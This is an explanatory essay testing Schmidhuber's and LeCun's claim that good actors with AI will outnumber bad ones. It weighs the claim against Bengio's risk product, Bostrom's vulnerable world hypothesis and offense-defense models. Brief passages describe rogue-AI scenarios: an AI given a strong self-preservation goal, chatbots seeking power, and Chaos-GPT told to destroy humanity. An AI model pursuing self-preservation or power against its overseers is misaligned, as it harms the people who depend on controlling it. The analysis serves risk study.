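# Schmidhuber's claim that good actors with AI will outnumber bad actors, and its critics

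## What Schmidhuber said and what the argument assumes

In 2023 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that fears about the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) were overblown. The short version of his argument in circulation is that people who want to do harm will get AI, but so will everyone else, and far more people mean well. Whether this is right matters a good deal for policy, because someone who accepts it has little reason to restrict who may download a powerful AI system.

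In this debate, a *good actor* is a person or group that uses AI for lawful and beneficial ends, and a *bad actor* is one that uses it to cause harm. *Misuse* means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, whereas *rogue AI* means a system that pursues harmful goals that no legitimate user gave it or controls. The physicist Max Tegmark illustrated the difference in an interview with Griffiths (2023). In his example, engineers learn to build a superintelligent AI that always obeys its owner, but the owner is the sort of person who commits mass shootings. Any harm would come from the owner's intentions, because the AI would be working as designed.

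Schmidhuber is scientific director of the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, in Lugano, and co-chairs a center for generative AI at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, according to the European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. In 1997 he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published the journal paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that can retain information across a long sequence such as a sentence. Tian (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, recounts that Apple's Siri and Google's translation service both used it. He has also spent years accusing Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, of republishing other people's ideas without credit. The quarrel is useful context because Hinton and Bengio were the most prominent scientists warning about AI in 2023, but it has no bearing on whether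 Schmidhuber is right about misuse.

In March 2023, Tegmark and Elon Musk championed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. At the start of May, Hinton left Google and told the BBC of a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power, as Taylor (2023) reported. At the end of the month, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put AI among the possible causes of human extinction. The signers were not all equally alarmed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but later remarked in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he ought to learn not to join group statements. He expected people to see any new security risks coming well in advance. He did worry that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every system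 of the same kind.

### The interviews of 2023

Schmidhuber took the other side in several interviews, including one with the Guardian in May in which he claimed that good actors with AI will outnumber bad ones. That month he also explained the historical part of his reasoning to Hessie Jones, who writes for Forbes. Jones asked whether he meant that opportunistic and beneficial uses of AI would balance out, and he replied with a history of weapons, from sticks and rocks through gunpowder and cannons to rockets and drones. At each step, he said, the people who used a new technology for their own ends came to face it themselves, because their opponents learned to use it against them. He expected the same to happen with AI, and he thought the AI arms race was nowhere near as great a threat to human existence as nuclear warheads.

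The history supports the claim that a weapon does not stay with one side for long. This is somewhat reassuring if defenders start out behind, but not if they start out ahead, because their weapons will spread too. The conclusion that society will be safe also requires something that gives good actors an advantage.

A few weeks later, on 15 June, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) recorded a long conversation with Schmidhuber. According to the episode notes, MLST's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said that nobody can stop the development of AI but that people can channel it. He saw a "tremendous bias towards good AI", meaning AI that is good for humans, because companies make money from AI that people want. He suspected that some people who wrote the warning letters were seeking attention, arguing that dystopias draw bigger audiences than documentaries about AI in healthcare. He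 again said he was much more worried about sixty-year-old technology that could wipe out civilization within two hours.

According to the fuller MLST notes, Schmidhuber granted that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever." He was similarly guarded in 2011, when the interviewer in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* asked how probable it was that badly done AI would wipe out humanity, and he answered, "Low for the next few months." His view is therefore best read as a judgment about odds and priorities, which a critic does not contradict just by pointing out that something could go wrong.

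### Later versions

Schmidhuber's fullest statement on malicious use dates from November 2024. In a question session hosted by the Spanish bank BBVA's education program, an audience member asked how people could prevent it. Schmidhuber (2024) replied in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that they could not. He said there is no "us" to prevent it, only eight billion people with different opinions about what is good for them, some of whom are fighting each other. He said Russia and Ukraine were both flying drones with AI on board, and neither would stop because for them it was a matter of life and death. The great powers, he argued, would all reason that if they held back, the others would gain an advantage.

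Schmidhuber then repeated the reassurance with numbers, saying that about 5 percent of AI research goes into better weapons and 95 percent into making human lives easier. He argued that companies want to sell things and customers buy only what they think is good for them, so companies compete to make AI that is good for the customer.

He gave no source for the two percentages, and they are best read as a rough impression. Even if they are exactly right, they measure the purpose of the research, and a bad actor can use results that somebody else produced for a good purpose. Much of AI is *dual-use*, meaning usable for both protection and harm. In his talk, he described with pride how his team's neural network won a competition in 2012 by picking out dangerous cells in images of breast tissue, and later mentioned that armies now use pattern recognition to pick out camouflaged tanks. If a hospital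 paid for a breakthrough in pattern recognition, the research would presumably count toward the 95 percent, but it would also help armies find tanks.

The commercial mechanism has a similar gap. It gives companies a reason to make AI that suits the buyer, but a fraudster who wants convincing emails is also a buyer, and the people who receive the emails have no part in the sale. The mechanism does support the more modest claim that most AI will be useful to most of the people who use it. LeCun, who made the same commercial point in his interview with Griffiths, acknowledged the exception, saying that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines "except if you have bad intentions."

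In his other restatements, Schmidhuber adds more about who will own the technology than about bad actors. In Shanghai in July 2024, he told Tian that cheap drones had shown that AI can be weaponized, but that AI did not currently pose new existential threats. The notes to Scarfe (2025), in *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, list commercial pressure for friendly AI and the hydrogen bomb comparison again, along with a prediction that many AIs with different goals will compete and collaborate, so that no single system dominates. That prediction is a reply to fears of rogue AI, but it resembles his reply about misuse because in both cases safety comes from having many parties with comparable powers.

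His forecast of cheap AI for everyone rests on a rule of thumb that he repeats in nearly every interview, namely that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. If a given amount of computing costs *C* today, then after *t* years it costs

*C* × 10^(−*t*/5),

which is a hundredth of the price after a decade. A data center worth $500 billion today will therefore be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, he says in a passage that *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a thread on the forum of the search engine Mojeek, quotes. Small computers with open-source software will by then do the work of today's data centers, and everyone will own "cheap but powerful and transparent AI." He was still saying so in July 2026. In the podcast transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he argues that no AI company can keep a lead, because an open-source model matches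 each record-breaking one a few months later. He compares AI to the car phone of a rich man he knew in the 1980s, who kept it in his Porsche. Forty years on, people in developing countries carry phones that are immensely more powerful.

He presents this as good news for "the little guy", and in most respects it surely is. But the formula also applies to people who want to do harm. A harmful project that needs a million dollars' worth of computing today will need ten thousand dollars' worth in ten years, and more people will be able to afford it.

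### The headcount

Schmidhuber spoke to Jones about opposing sides that end up with the same weapons, and in 2024 he gave percentages for research. None of the statements covered so far is a count of good and bad people, so the claim people associate with him, that good actors with AI will outnumber bad ones, is best treated as a summary of his position.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did say outright that good actors outnumber bad ones. In June 2023 he was in Toronto to debate whether AI research poses an existential threat. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell were to argue that it does not, against Tegmark and Bengio. Before the debate, Griffiths asked him whether AI might empower people who want to do horrible things. LeCun agreed that this was a danger, but said it had existed since the first proto-human picked up a bone, and that societies had had countermeasures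 for just as long. He said bad actors who get hold of powerful AI will face stronger AI on the other side, because good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded." His example was social media, where platforms rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

The example is a real success for defenders, but the conditions favored them. The platform controls its own service, so it can inspect every post and delete posts after they go up. If it misses a few, the damage is usually limited. Defenders of some other targets lack these advantages.

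The clearest version of "Schmidhuber's argument" comes from LeCun, though it differs slightly from Schmidhuber's own. LeCun expects the good side to have better AI because it has more money, while Schmidhuber expects everyone to have much the same AI because prices fall and open-source developers catch up. The more fully Schmidhuber's forecast comes true, the smaller the advantage LeCun relies on. Money would still help, since a rich defender could run a thousand copies of a model where a poor attacker runs one, but their models would be about equally good.

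### The argument in premises

A version that both men could accept goes like this:

1. Good actors far outnumber bad actors.
2. Good actors will have AI at least as capable as the AI that bad actors have.
3. If good actors have equal or better tools and greater numbers, they can protect society adequately against bad actors.

Therefore, fears of misuse are overblown.

The critics in Toronto did not dispute that good actors will outnumber bad ones. Bengio told Griffiths that once very powerful AI is easily accessible, it is "almost certain" that some people will give it instructions, out of malice or misunderstanding, that could lead to catastrophe. That is consistent with such people being a tiny minority. It is hard to say who counts as a good actor, since Schmidhuber himself remarked that there is no "us" and that both armies in a war use AI for what they regard as good reasons. But if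 bad actors are terrorists and extortionists, as in most discussions of misuse, the first premise seems sound.

The claim about equal tools is an empirical forecast, which LeCun and Schmidhuber support in the two ways just described. It does not specify what the good actors do with their tools. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is a good actor with excellent AI, but it does nothing to stop a cyberattack on the power grid.

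The argument depends most on the assumption that greater numbers and equal tools will give good actors adequate protection. Whether they do depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If preventing a certain kind of attack costs ten times as much as mounting it, good actors will be protected if they spend twenty times as much as bad actors, but not if they spend only five times as much. The headcount and the forecast of equal tools help estimate how much each side *can* spend, but not how much it *needs* to spend, which AI could raise or lower.

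"Overblown" is also ambiguous. The Toronto debate was about existential threats, and Schmidhuber's standard of comparison is nuclear war, by which many terrible things count as minor. Mitchell reached a similar conclusion without assuming that good actors would outnumber bad ones. She told Griffiths that the bad actor scenario was the only plausible route to existential disaster, but doubted that AI gave anyone a special new power to destroy humanity, because any such plot would have to get past society's layers of institutions and technology. Someone could agree with Mitchell about extinction and still think it reasonable to fear, for example, a crippling attack on a country's hospitals.

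Neither Schmidhuber nor LeCun argues at any length for the step to adequate protection. Schmidhuber came closest in 2024, when he was discussing medical AI and self-driving cars. He pointed out that airbags occasionally kill people, for instance by trapping a driver whose car has gone into a river. Spain made them compulsory anyway, because they cut road deaths from perhaps twenty a day to five (the figures are his guesses), and he expects societies to judge AI "in every application" by the same statistical approach. Applied to misuse, this would mean accepting AI if the good that people do with it comfortably exceeds the harm. The method is sound for airbags because one that fires at the wrong moment endangers only the people in that car, so no single failure can cancel out the lives that all the others save. The same reasoning would apply to AI only if the worst single misuse were similarly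 small compared with the total benefit.

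## Does it help that good actors are the majority?

Bengio argues that even if most people are compassionate, a handful of violent or misguided ones could do major harm if they got hold of a dangerous enough technology. He made this argument in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted on his blog in June 2023, in response to the question of why anyone in their right mind would ask a computer to destroy humanity. He also pointed out that history is full of genocides and ruinous wars. Somebody had already told an AI program called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, as a joke, and it was harmless only because the AI of 2023 was not competent enough. In a television discussion that month, Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, he gave as examples of dangerous users a small organization, somebody who believes a conspiracy theory, terrorists, and an army.

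Whether a few bad actors are enough to cause serious harm depends on how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a single success does.

### One success among many attempts

Suppose that *N* people would carry out a certain attack if they could, and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of succeeding. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

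1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For a thousand attackers, this gives:

| Each attacker's chance of success | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | above 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

The number of good actors does not appear in the formula, so a larger majority helps only if some of its members do something that causes attacks to fail. The majority does pay for police, intelligence services and security engineers, and fear of prison presumably deters many people who would otherwise attempt an attack. All of this lowers *p* (counting a would-be attacker who gives up as a failure), and it could easily be the difference between the top row of the table and the bottom one. So LeCun was right to mention money as well as numbers.

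Now suppose that the thousand attackers are fraudsters, each hoping to steal $10,000. The expected loss is *N* × *p* × $10,000, so cutting *p* from 1 percent to 0.01 percent cuts the expected loss from $100,000 to $1,000, and a bank can refund the remaining victims. If one successful attack would instead cause an irreversible catastrophe, the same improvement in defenses lowers the chance of disaster from near certainty to 9.5 percent, which is a large reduction but still not adequate protection.

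Early improvements also do less to prevent catastrophe than to prevent fraud. Going from the first row to the second prevents nine out of ten successful frauds, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only a bit over a third, because a single success is enough to cause one. Further down the table, cutting *p* by 90 percent cuts either risk by about 90 percent. The majority argument is therefore much stronger for many small harms than for one irreversible harm, where good actors' efforts reduce the risk proportionally only once they have already made success very unlikely.

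Many harms fall in between. In the Noema interview *AI & Drones*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt imagines a defense that intercepts 97 percent of the drones and missiles fired at shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. If an attacker sends a hundred, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95 percent. Schmidt points out that the remaining 3 percent are enough to sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, after which insurers raise their premiums, ships take other routes and energy prices go up. The world can recover, but the damage is out of proportion to the number of hits.

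The table covers a single round of attempts, and attackers can try again next year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended the calculation over time. If *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year, then civilization survives *y* years with probability

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*),

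and its median lifespan is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. As a rough guide to how many people might be able to exploit some future technique for making a plague, Sotos searched the medical literature and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts that figure into the formula with a one-in-a-million annual chance per person, and gets a median lifespan of 3.8 years.

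This is an illustration, not a forecast. No such technique is known, and Sotos says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. His model also accounts for defense, since good defenses reduce the number of people able to end civilization. The trade-off between the model's two numbers seems right. If ten times as many people can use a technology, each must be ten times less likely to use it destructively, or the risk goes up. Schmidhuber's forecast of powerful AI for everyone implies that the number of people able to end civilization will grow, at least through attacks in which AI is the bottleneck.

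### Incompetent attackers and copied methods

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes bioterrorism so far as "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy." The post attributes this mostly to technological limits, and says large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, this weakens the reply that most people who want to cause mass destruction are bad at it.

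Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modeled the effect of such limits in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps to release a biological agent, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one. They found that the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak actors. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

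Suppose, for example, that a thousand weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of completing any given step of an attack, and one strong actor has a 90 percent chance. If the attack takes ten steps, each weak actor succeeds with probability 0.1^10, so the expected number of successes is 0.0000001 for all the weak actors combined and 0.35 for the strong one. If it takes two steps, the expected numbers are 10 and 0.81. Incompetence therefore protects very well against long and difficult attacks, but this protection shrinks quickly if a tool does most of the steps for the user.

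A low average level of skill can also be misleading. Sotos points out that in his model, a single capable person who is certain to act ends civilization at once, regardless of everyone else. If a thousand attackers each have a 0.1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If instead 999 of them have no chance and one is sure to succeed, the average is still 0.1 percent, but a successful attack is certain.

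Another reply is that the attempts are not independent. Suppose all thousand attackers copy the same recipe from the internet, and there is a 0.01 percent chance that it works, for all of them or none. The chance of at least one success is then 0.01 percent rather than 9.5 percent. This is a good reason not to take the table literally, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk. If the recipe does work, there are a thousand successes instead of one. Attempts also influence each other over time, since both defenders and other attackers learn from a failed attack. However the attempts are related, the chance of at least one success cannot exceed *N* × *p*, which is 10 percent in this example.

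### Bengio's risk product

Bengio broke the danger into four statements and invited readers to assign their own probability to each. He assumed in all four that society makes no relevant change to regulation. He defined a superhuman AI as one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks.

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
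- *B*: given A, someone will intentionally tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- *C*: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- *D*: given A, and B or C, existing defensive measures will protect humanity from catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

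P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle factor uses the one-success formula again to give the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With illustrative values of 50 percent for P_A, 80 percent for P_B, 50 percent for P_C and 90 percent for P_D, the middle factor is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5 percent. Bengio suggested polling experts and averaging the product over their answers.

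Schmidhuber can hardly rely on a low P_A, because he expects powerful AI to become cheap, and he told his Spanish audience in 2024 that malicious use was impossible to prevent, which suggests a high P_B. His reassurance therefore amounts to a high P_D. This is a reasonable place to put one's hopes, since raising P_D from 90 to 99 percent cuts the risk in the example to 0.45 percent, whereas halving P_B only brings it down to 3.5 percent. He could also fairly complain that statement D mentions only *existing* defenses, when his whole point is that the defenders will have better AI too. (Bengio agreed that AI could help with defense, though he would not trust it alone.)

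But P_D is the probability that defenses stop every attempt. If there are a thousand independent attackers and defenses stop each one with probability 99.99 percent, then P_D is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. The figure in the example, which may look pessimistic about society's defenses, therefore assumes that they fail only once in ten thousand attempts.

Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much." The table shows that he is right when *p* is small. If *p* is 0.01 percent, going from a thousand attackers to one lowers the chance of a success from 9.5 percent to 0.01 percent, a factor of about 950. If *p* is 1 percent, the same change lowers the chance from near certainty to 1 percent, a factor of 100. Restrictions would reduce the risk by less than this if the attackers who got around them were the most determined.

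### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the worry beyond AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

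The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half for over a decade.

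Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, so the table above would understate the number of attackers even if 99.9999 percent of humanity were good actors.

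Not every dangerous technology produces a vulnerable world. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would probably escape. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from one release, he expects civilization would probably not last more than a few years, even though the attackers are no more numerous or skilled.

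He also considers making people nicer, and concludes that halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5 or 10 percent of this kind of risk. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. It might be one or thousands, and each order of magnitude seems about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans five orders, the change matters in about 0.3/5, or 6 percent, of cases. This is rather discouraging for the majority argument, since even a big shift in the balance between good and bad people would usually not decide the outcome.

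Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in his reply *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. People warn that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking have this effect, he wrote, but he had yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend. He quoted Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons per dollar and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", because people can find extreme scenarios to support less government as well as more, and weighing one set against the other is very hard.

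Hanson's objection about the missing data has some force, particularly against anyone who says that the danger is already growing. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems when a catastrophe needs only one success. If 300 attackers have tried and all have failed, each one's chance of success could still have been as high as 1 percent, because 300 failures in a row would then happen about 5 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance each, another thousand attackers would almost certainly include at least one who succeeds. The record also covers only attempts made with the tools that people had at the time.

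### Who counts as a good actor

All the calculations so far treat a bad actor as a person with an unusual wish to destroy. Rebecca Hersman and Nelson, quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, complain that AI companies pay too much attention to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist groups. If the most capable attackers are governments, a count of the world's people is irrelevant, because there are only about two hundred governments and each can direct the work of many thousands of well-meaning citizens. A government may also protect its own population while attacking another, so the same army can be a good actor to some people and a bad actor to others. The majority can't simply rely on the police either. For the worst cases, Bostrom explores near-total surveillance, which he acknowledges could make oppression more likely.

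Companies are also hard to sort into good and bad actors. Bengio told Democracy Now! that society wants corporations to provide useful goods and services, but the most it can do is let them pursue profit within the law. He said they sometimes find loopholes or influence the laws themselves.

Some harms do not require bad actors. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities in which ordinary incentives lead a great many people to do slightly damaging things. His example is climate change, which the majority causes and which would not be a problem if only a small fraction of today's drivers drove. He also describes the "unilateralist's curse", which affects people who share the same good aims but judge the facts differently. Suppose a hundred well-meaning laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous recipe is safe to publish. The chance that at least one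 publishes it is 87 percent, and adding more good laboratories raises it.

Schmidhuber's claim counts people who use AI, so it does not cover rogue AI. Sotos notes that machines could be added to his *E* if they had the means to end civilization. Schmidhuber's argument would have to include them, because he expects a world full of AIs with different goals, and knowing that most of their owners meant well would not be enough.

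He had written about this long before the 2023 interviews. In the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quoted one of his papers, where he had written that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed." He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users will give their AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans. He expected the laws of physics and the available resources to determine which of these AIs multiply and become dominant, and wrote that the survivors will define which values are good "in hindsight."

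Schmidhuber was predicting this outcome, not endorsing it, and he may have changed his mind by 2023. But the prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that good actors will keep society safe. If the survivors decide what "good" means, the good side wins by definition, even if the survivors are machines with no interest in people. The claim can reassure people alive today only if it uses "good" in the ordinary sense, and the 2011 passage gives no reason to think that goals that are good in that sense would have an advantage in the competition. One reader of the interview, jimrandomh, agreed with the forecast and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn what jimrandomh saw as the next conclusion, that anyone who finds such a recipe should not publish it.

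## Does the same tool help attackers and defenders equally?

In June 2023, LeCun told a technology conference in Paris that AI is "intrinsically good", because it amplifies human intelligence and smarter people make better things happen. Later that month, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that he was not convinced "good AI that is trying to stop bad AI" from getting control would win. Both remarks appear in CTV News' *Godfather of AI shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans*. Hinton seems to have had rogue AI in mind at least as much as misuse, although according to Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023), he also said that AI is only as good as the people who make it. Neither report gives much of an argument for his doubt, and LeCun and Schmidhuber had not argued at any length for the opposite view, that AI will help defenders enough to keep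 up with attackers.

Military scholars have argued about similar questions for decades. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the offense-defense balance as a way to judge how likely war is. As attack becomes easier relative to defense, neighboring states feel more threatened and are more tempted to strike first. In a standard example, the grueling battles of the First World War surprised the European powers, supposedly because they had not noticed how much machine guns and barbed wire favored the defender.

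Sean Lynn-Jones measured the offense-defense balance in money. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann use a similar cost ratio in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replying to critics who said that the theory lacked an agreed definition and that nobody could measure the balance. A rule of thumb for ground wars is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many people believe attackers have the advantage in computer security, though experts have not agreed.

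If each kind of attack had one fixed ratio, we could test Schmidhuber's reassurance just by comparing that ratio with what good and bad actors spend.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance between attack and defense can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because an attacker can go around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have done better.

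This matters for Schmidhuber's forecast because cheaper computing gives both sides more to work with, even if the ratio between them stays the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to *zero days*, which are software vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a system contains *N* vulnerabilities, of which an attacker finds *A* at random and the defenders independently find *D*. The chance that the defenders have missed any given vulnerability is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker can expect to know about

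*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

vulnerabilities that the defenders do not. (Neither side can find more than *N*.) For a system with 100 vulnerabilities, this gives:

| Vulnerabilities the attacker finds | Expected zero days if defenders make the same effort | Expected zero days if defenders make five times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

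If attackers and defenders look equally hard for vulnerabilities, increasing the effort on both sides helps the attackers until each side has found half the vulnerabilities. After that, more effort helps the defenders, because they miss fewer and fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also find it in a model of ground invasions.

The last column supports LeCun's point about money, since defenders who make five times the effort find every vulnerability when the attacker has found only 20. But although defenders find five times as many as the attacker in every row until there are none left to find, the number the attacker can expect to find that defenders have missed rises from about one to five before it falls to zero. If cheaper computing multiplied everyone's efforts by ten every five years, a society that started in the top row would be worse off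 after five years and safe after ten. So knowing that good actors have more resources is not enough to tell whether the next improvement in AI will make society safer.

The model leaves out several things. It assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities, whereas real developers write new code all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimized tools might lead both sides to the same vulnerabilities, which would favor defense. Schmidhuber could make something of this. If everyone has the same AI and it finds the same flaws for everyone, a defender who runs it first can fix all the flaws that an attacker would have found. (An attacker who runs it first gets the whole list, of course.)

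The model also treats a vulnerability as harmless once a defender has found it, though the defender still has to fix it. Defenders must also make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), discussing the model, calls it trivial that an attacker who invests something has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. An organization that doesn't install free patches may not use cheap AI to find more flaws either.

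More investment does not always end up favoring defense. It will if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and full coverage stops the attack, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that such coverage is possible against missiles. If a ship divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* incoming missiles, each interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

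*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose interceptors work 90 percent of the time, surviving missiles always hit, and the ship fires one interceptor per missile. Ten missiles then produce one hit, and a thousand produce a hundred. Firing two interceptors per missile reduces the hundred hits to ten, but at any fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, hits grow in proportion to the number of missiles. The ship can't keep adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

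They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. Good actors could then fail to protect people despite having better AI and far more money.

### Attackers' and defenders' advantages

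*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI is currently more useful to attackers because the two sides have different jobs. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders must guard against all of them. After a developer writes a patch, people still have to test it, resolve conflicts with other software, install it everywhere and check that it works. Attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime, and they can also attack systems that nobody ever patches.

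Attackers can also put up with unreliable tools. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at breaking into a network only 5 percent of the time. In a hundred independent attempts, it has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose a hospital's AI agent makes changes to its network correctly 95 percent of the time. It has a 0.6 percent chance of making a hundred changes without a mistake, and any mistake might shut down equipment that patients need. The hospital may reasonably refuse to use this agent, even though it is far more reliable than the attacker's. This asymmetry should shrink as AI becomes more reliable, and repairs may also get somewhat faster if AI can do the testing.

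The law also restricts defenders. A company generally may not break into a criminal's computers to stop an attack, even though the criminal can break into computers anywhere in the world. But Lohn counts attackers' illegitimacy as an advantage for defenders. A criminal has to hide from the police and cannot openly hire staff.

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. One of the defensive arguments is essentially Schmidhuber's claim, that defenders outnumber attackers. Others are that defenders design their own networks, can observe what happens inside them, and can make an attacker get through several layers of protection. The arguments for attackers include that they choose whom to attack, when, and for what purpose. Lohn did not try to add up the two lists, and concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer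 about which side AI will help.

Layered defenses partly reverse the argument that attackers need only one success, because within a single attack the defenders need to catch the intruder only once. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and the defenders have an independent 20 percent chance of catching the intruder at each. The intruder gets through all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Mediocre detectors can therefore add up to a fairly good defense, although the problem of many attackers remains.

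How well this works depends on speed. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), if detection slows relative to the attack, the number of layers must grow in proportion. It is unclear which side AI will speed up more. Some steps of an attack leave it little room to help, since attackers already scan networks automatically, the connection limits how fast they can move stolen files, and a phishing email has to wait for somebody to open it. Defenders can also deliberately slow attacks, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account after failed logins. Attackers often go slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

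Defenders' larger total budget helps them less than its size suggests because they don't pool the money. Banks and large technology companies can pay for round-the-clock security teams, but Lohn notes that smaller organizations make up much of the critical infrastructure and can't afford the best people. Attackers can choose to target these smaller organizations. In LeCun's favor, large companies also write and repair software that everyone else uses, so some of their spending protects small organizations too. That protection is weakest when an organization such as a water utility has to install the repairs itself on old equipment, rather than receiving them automatically.

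### Whether defenders will have equal tools

Even if good actors as a group have AI at least as capable as the bad actors' AI, the people under attack may not. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) considers a country whose adversaries attack it with frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, while its own defenders can't get equivalent models because of price, lack of infrastructure or another state's export controls.

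A developer could give defenders a new model before anyone else, which is probably the simplest way to make their tools better than the attackers' for a while. But Schmidhuber expects open-source developers to match every leading model within a few months, so by his forecast the head start would be short. It would be enough time to fix a web browser that updates itself, but perhaps not a hospital scanner that the manufacturer has to recertify after each change.

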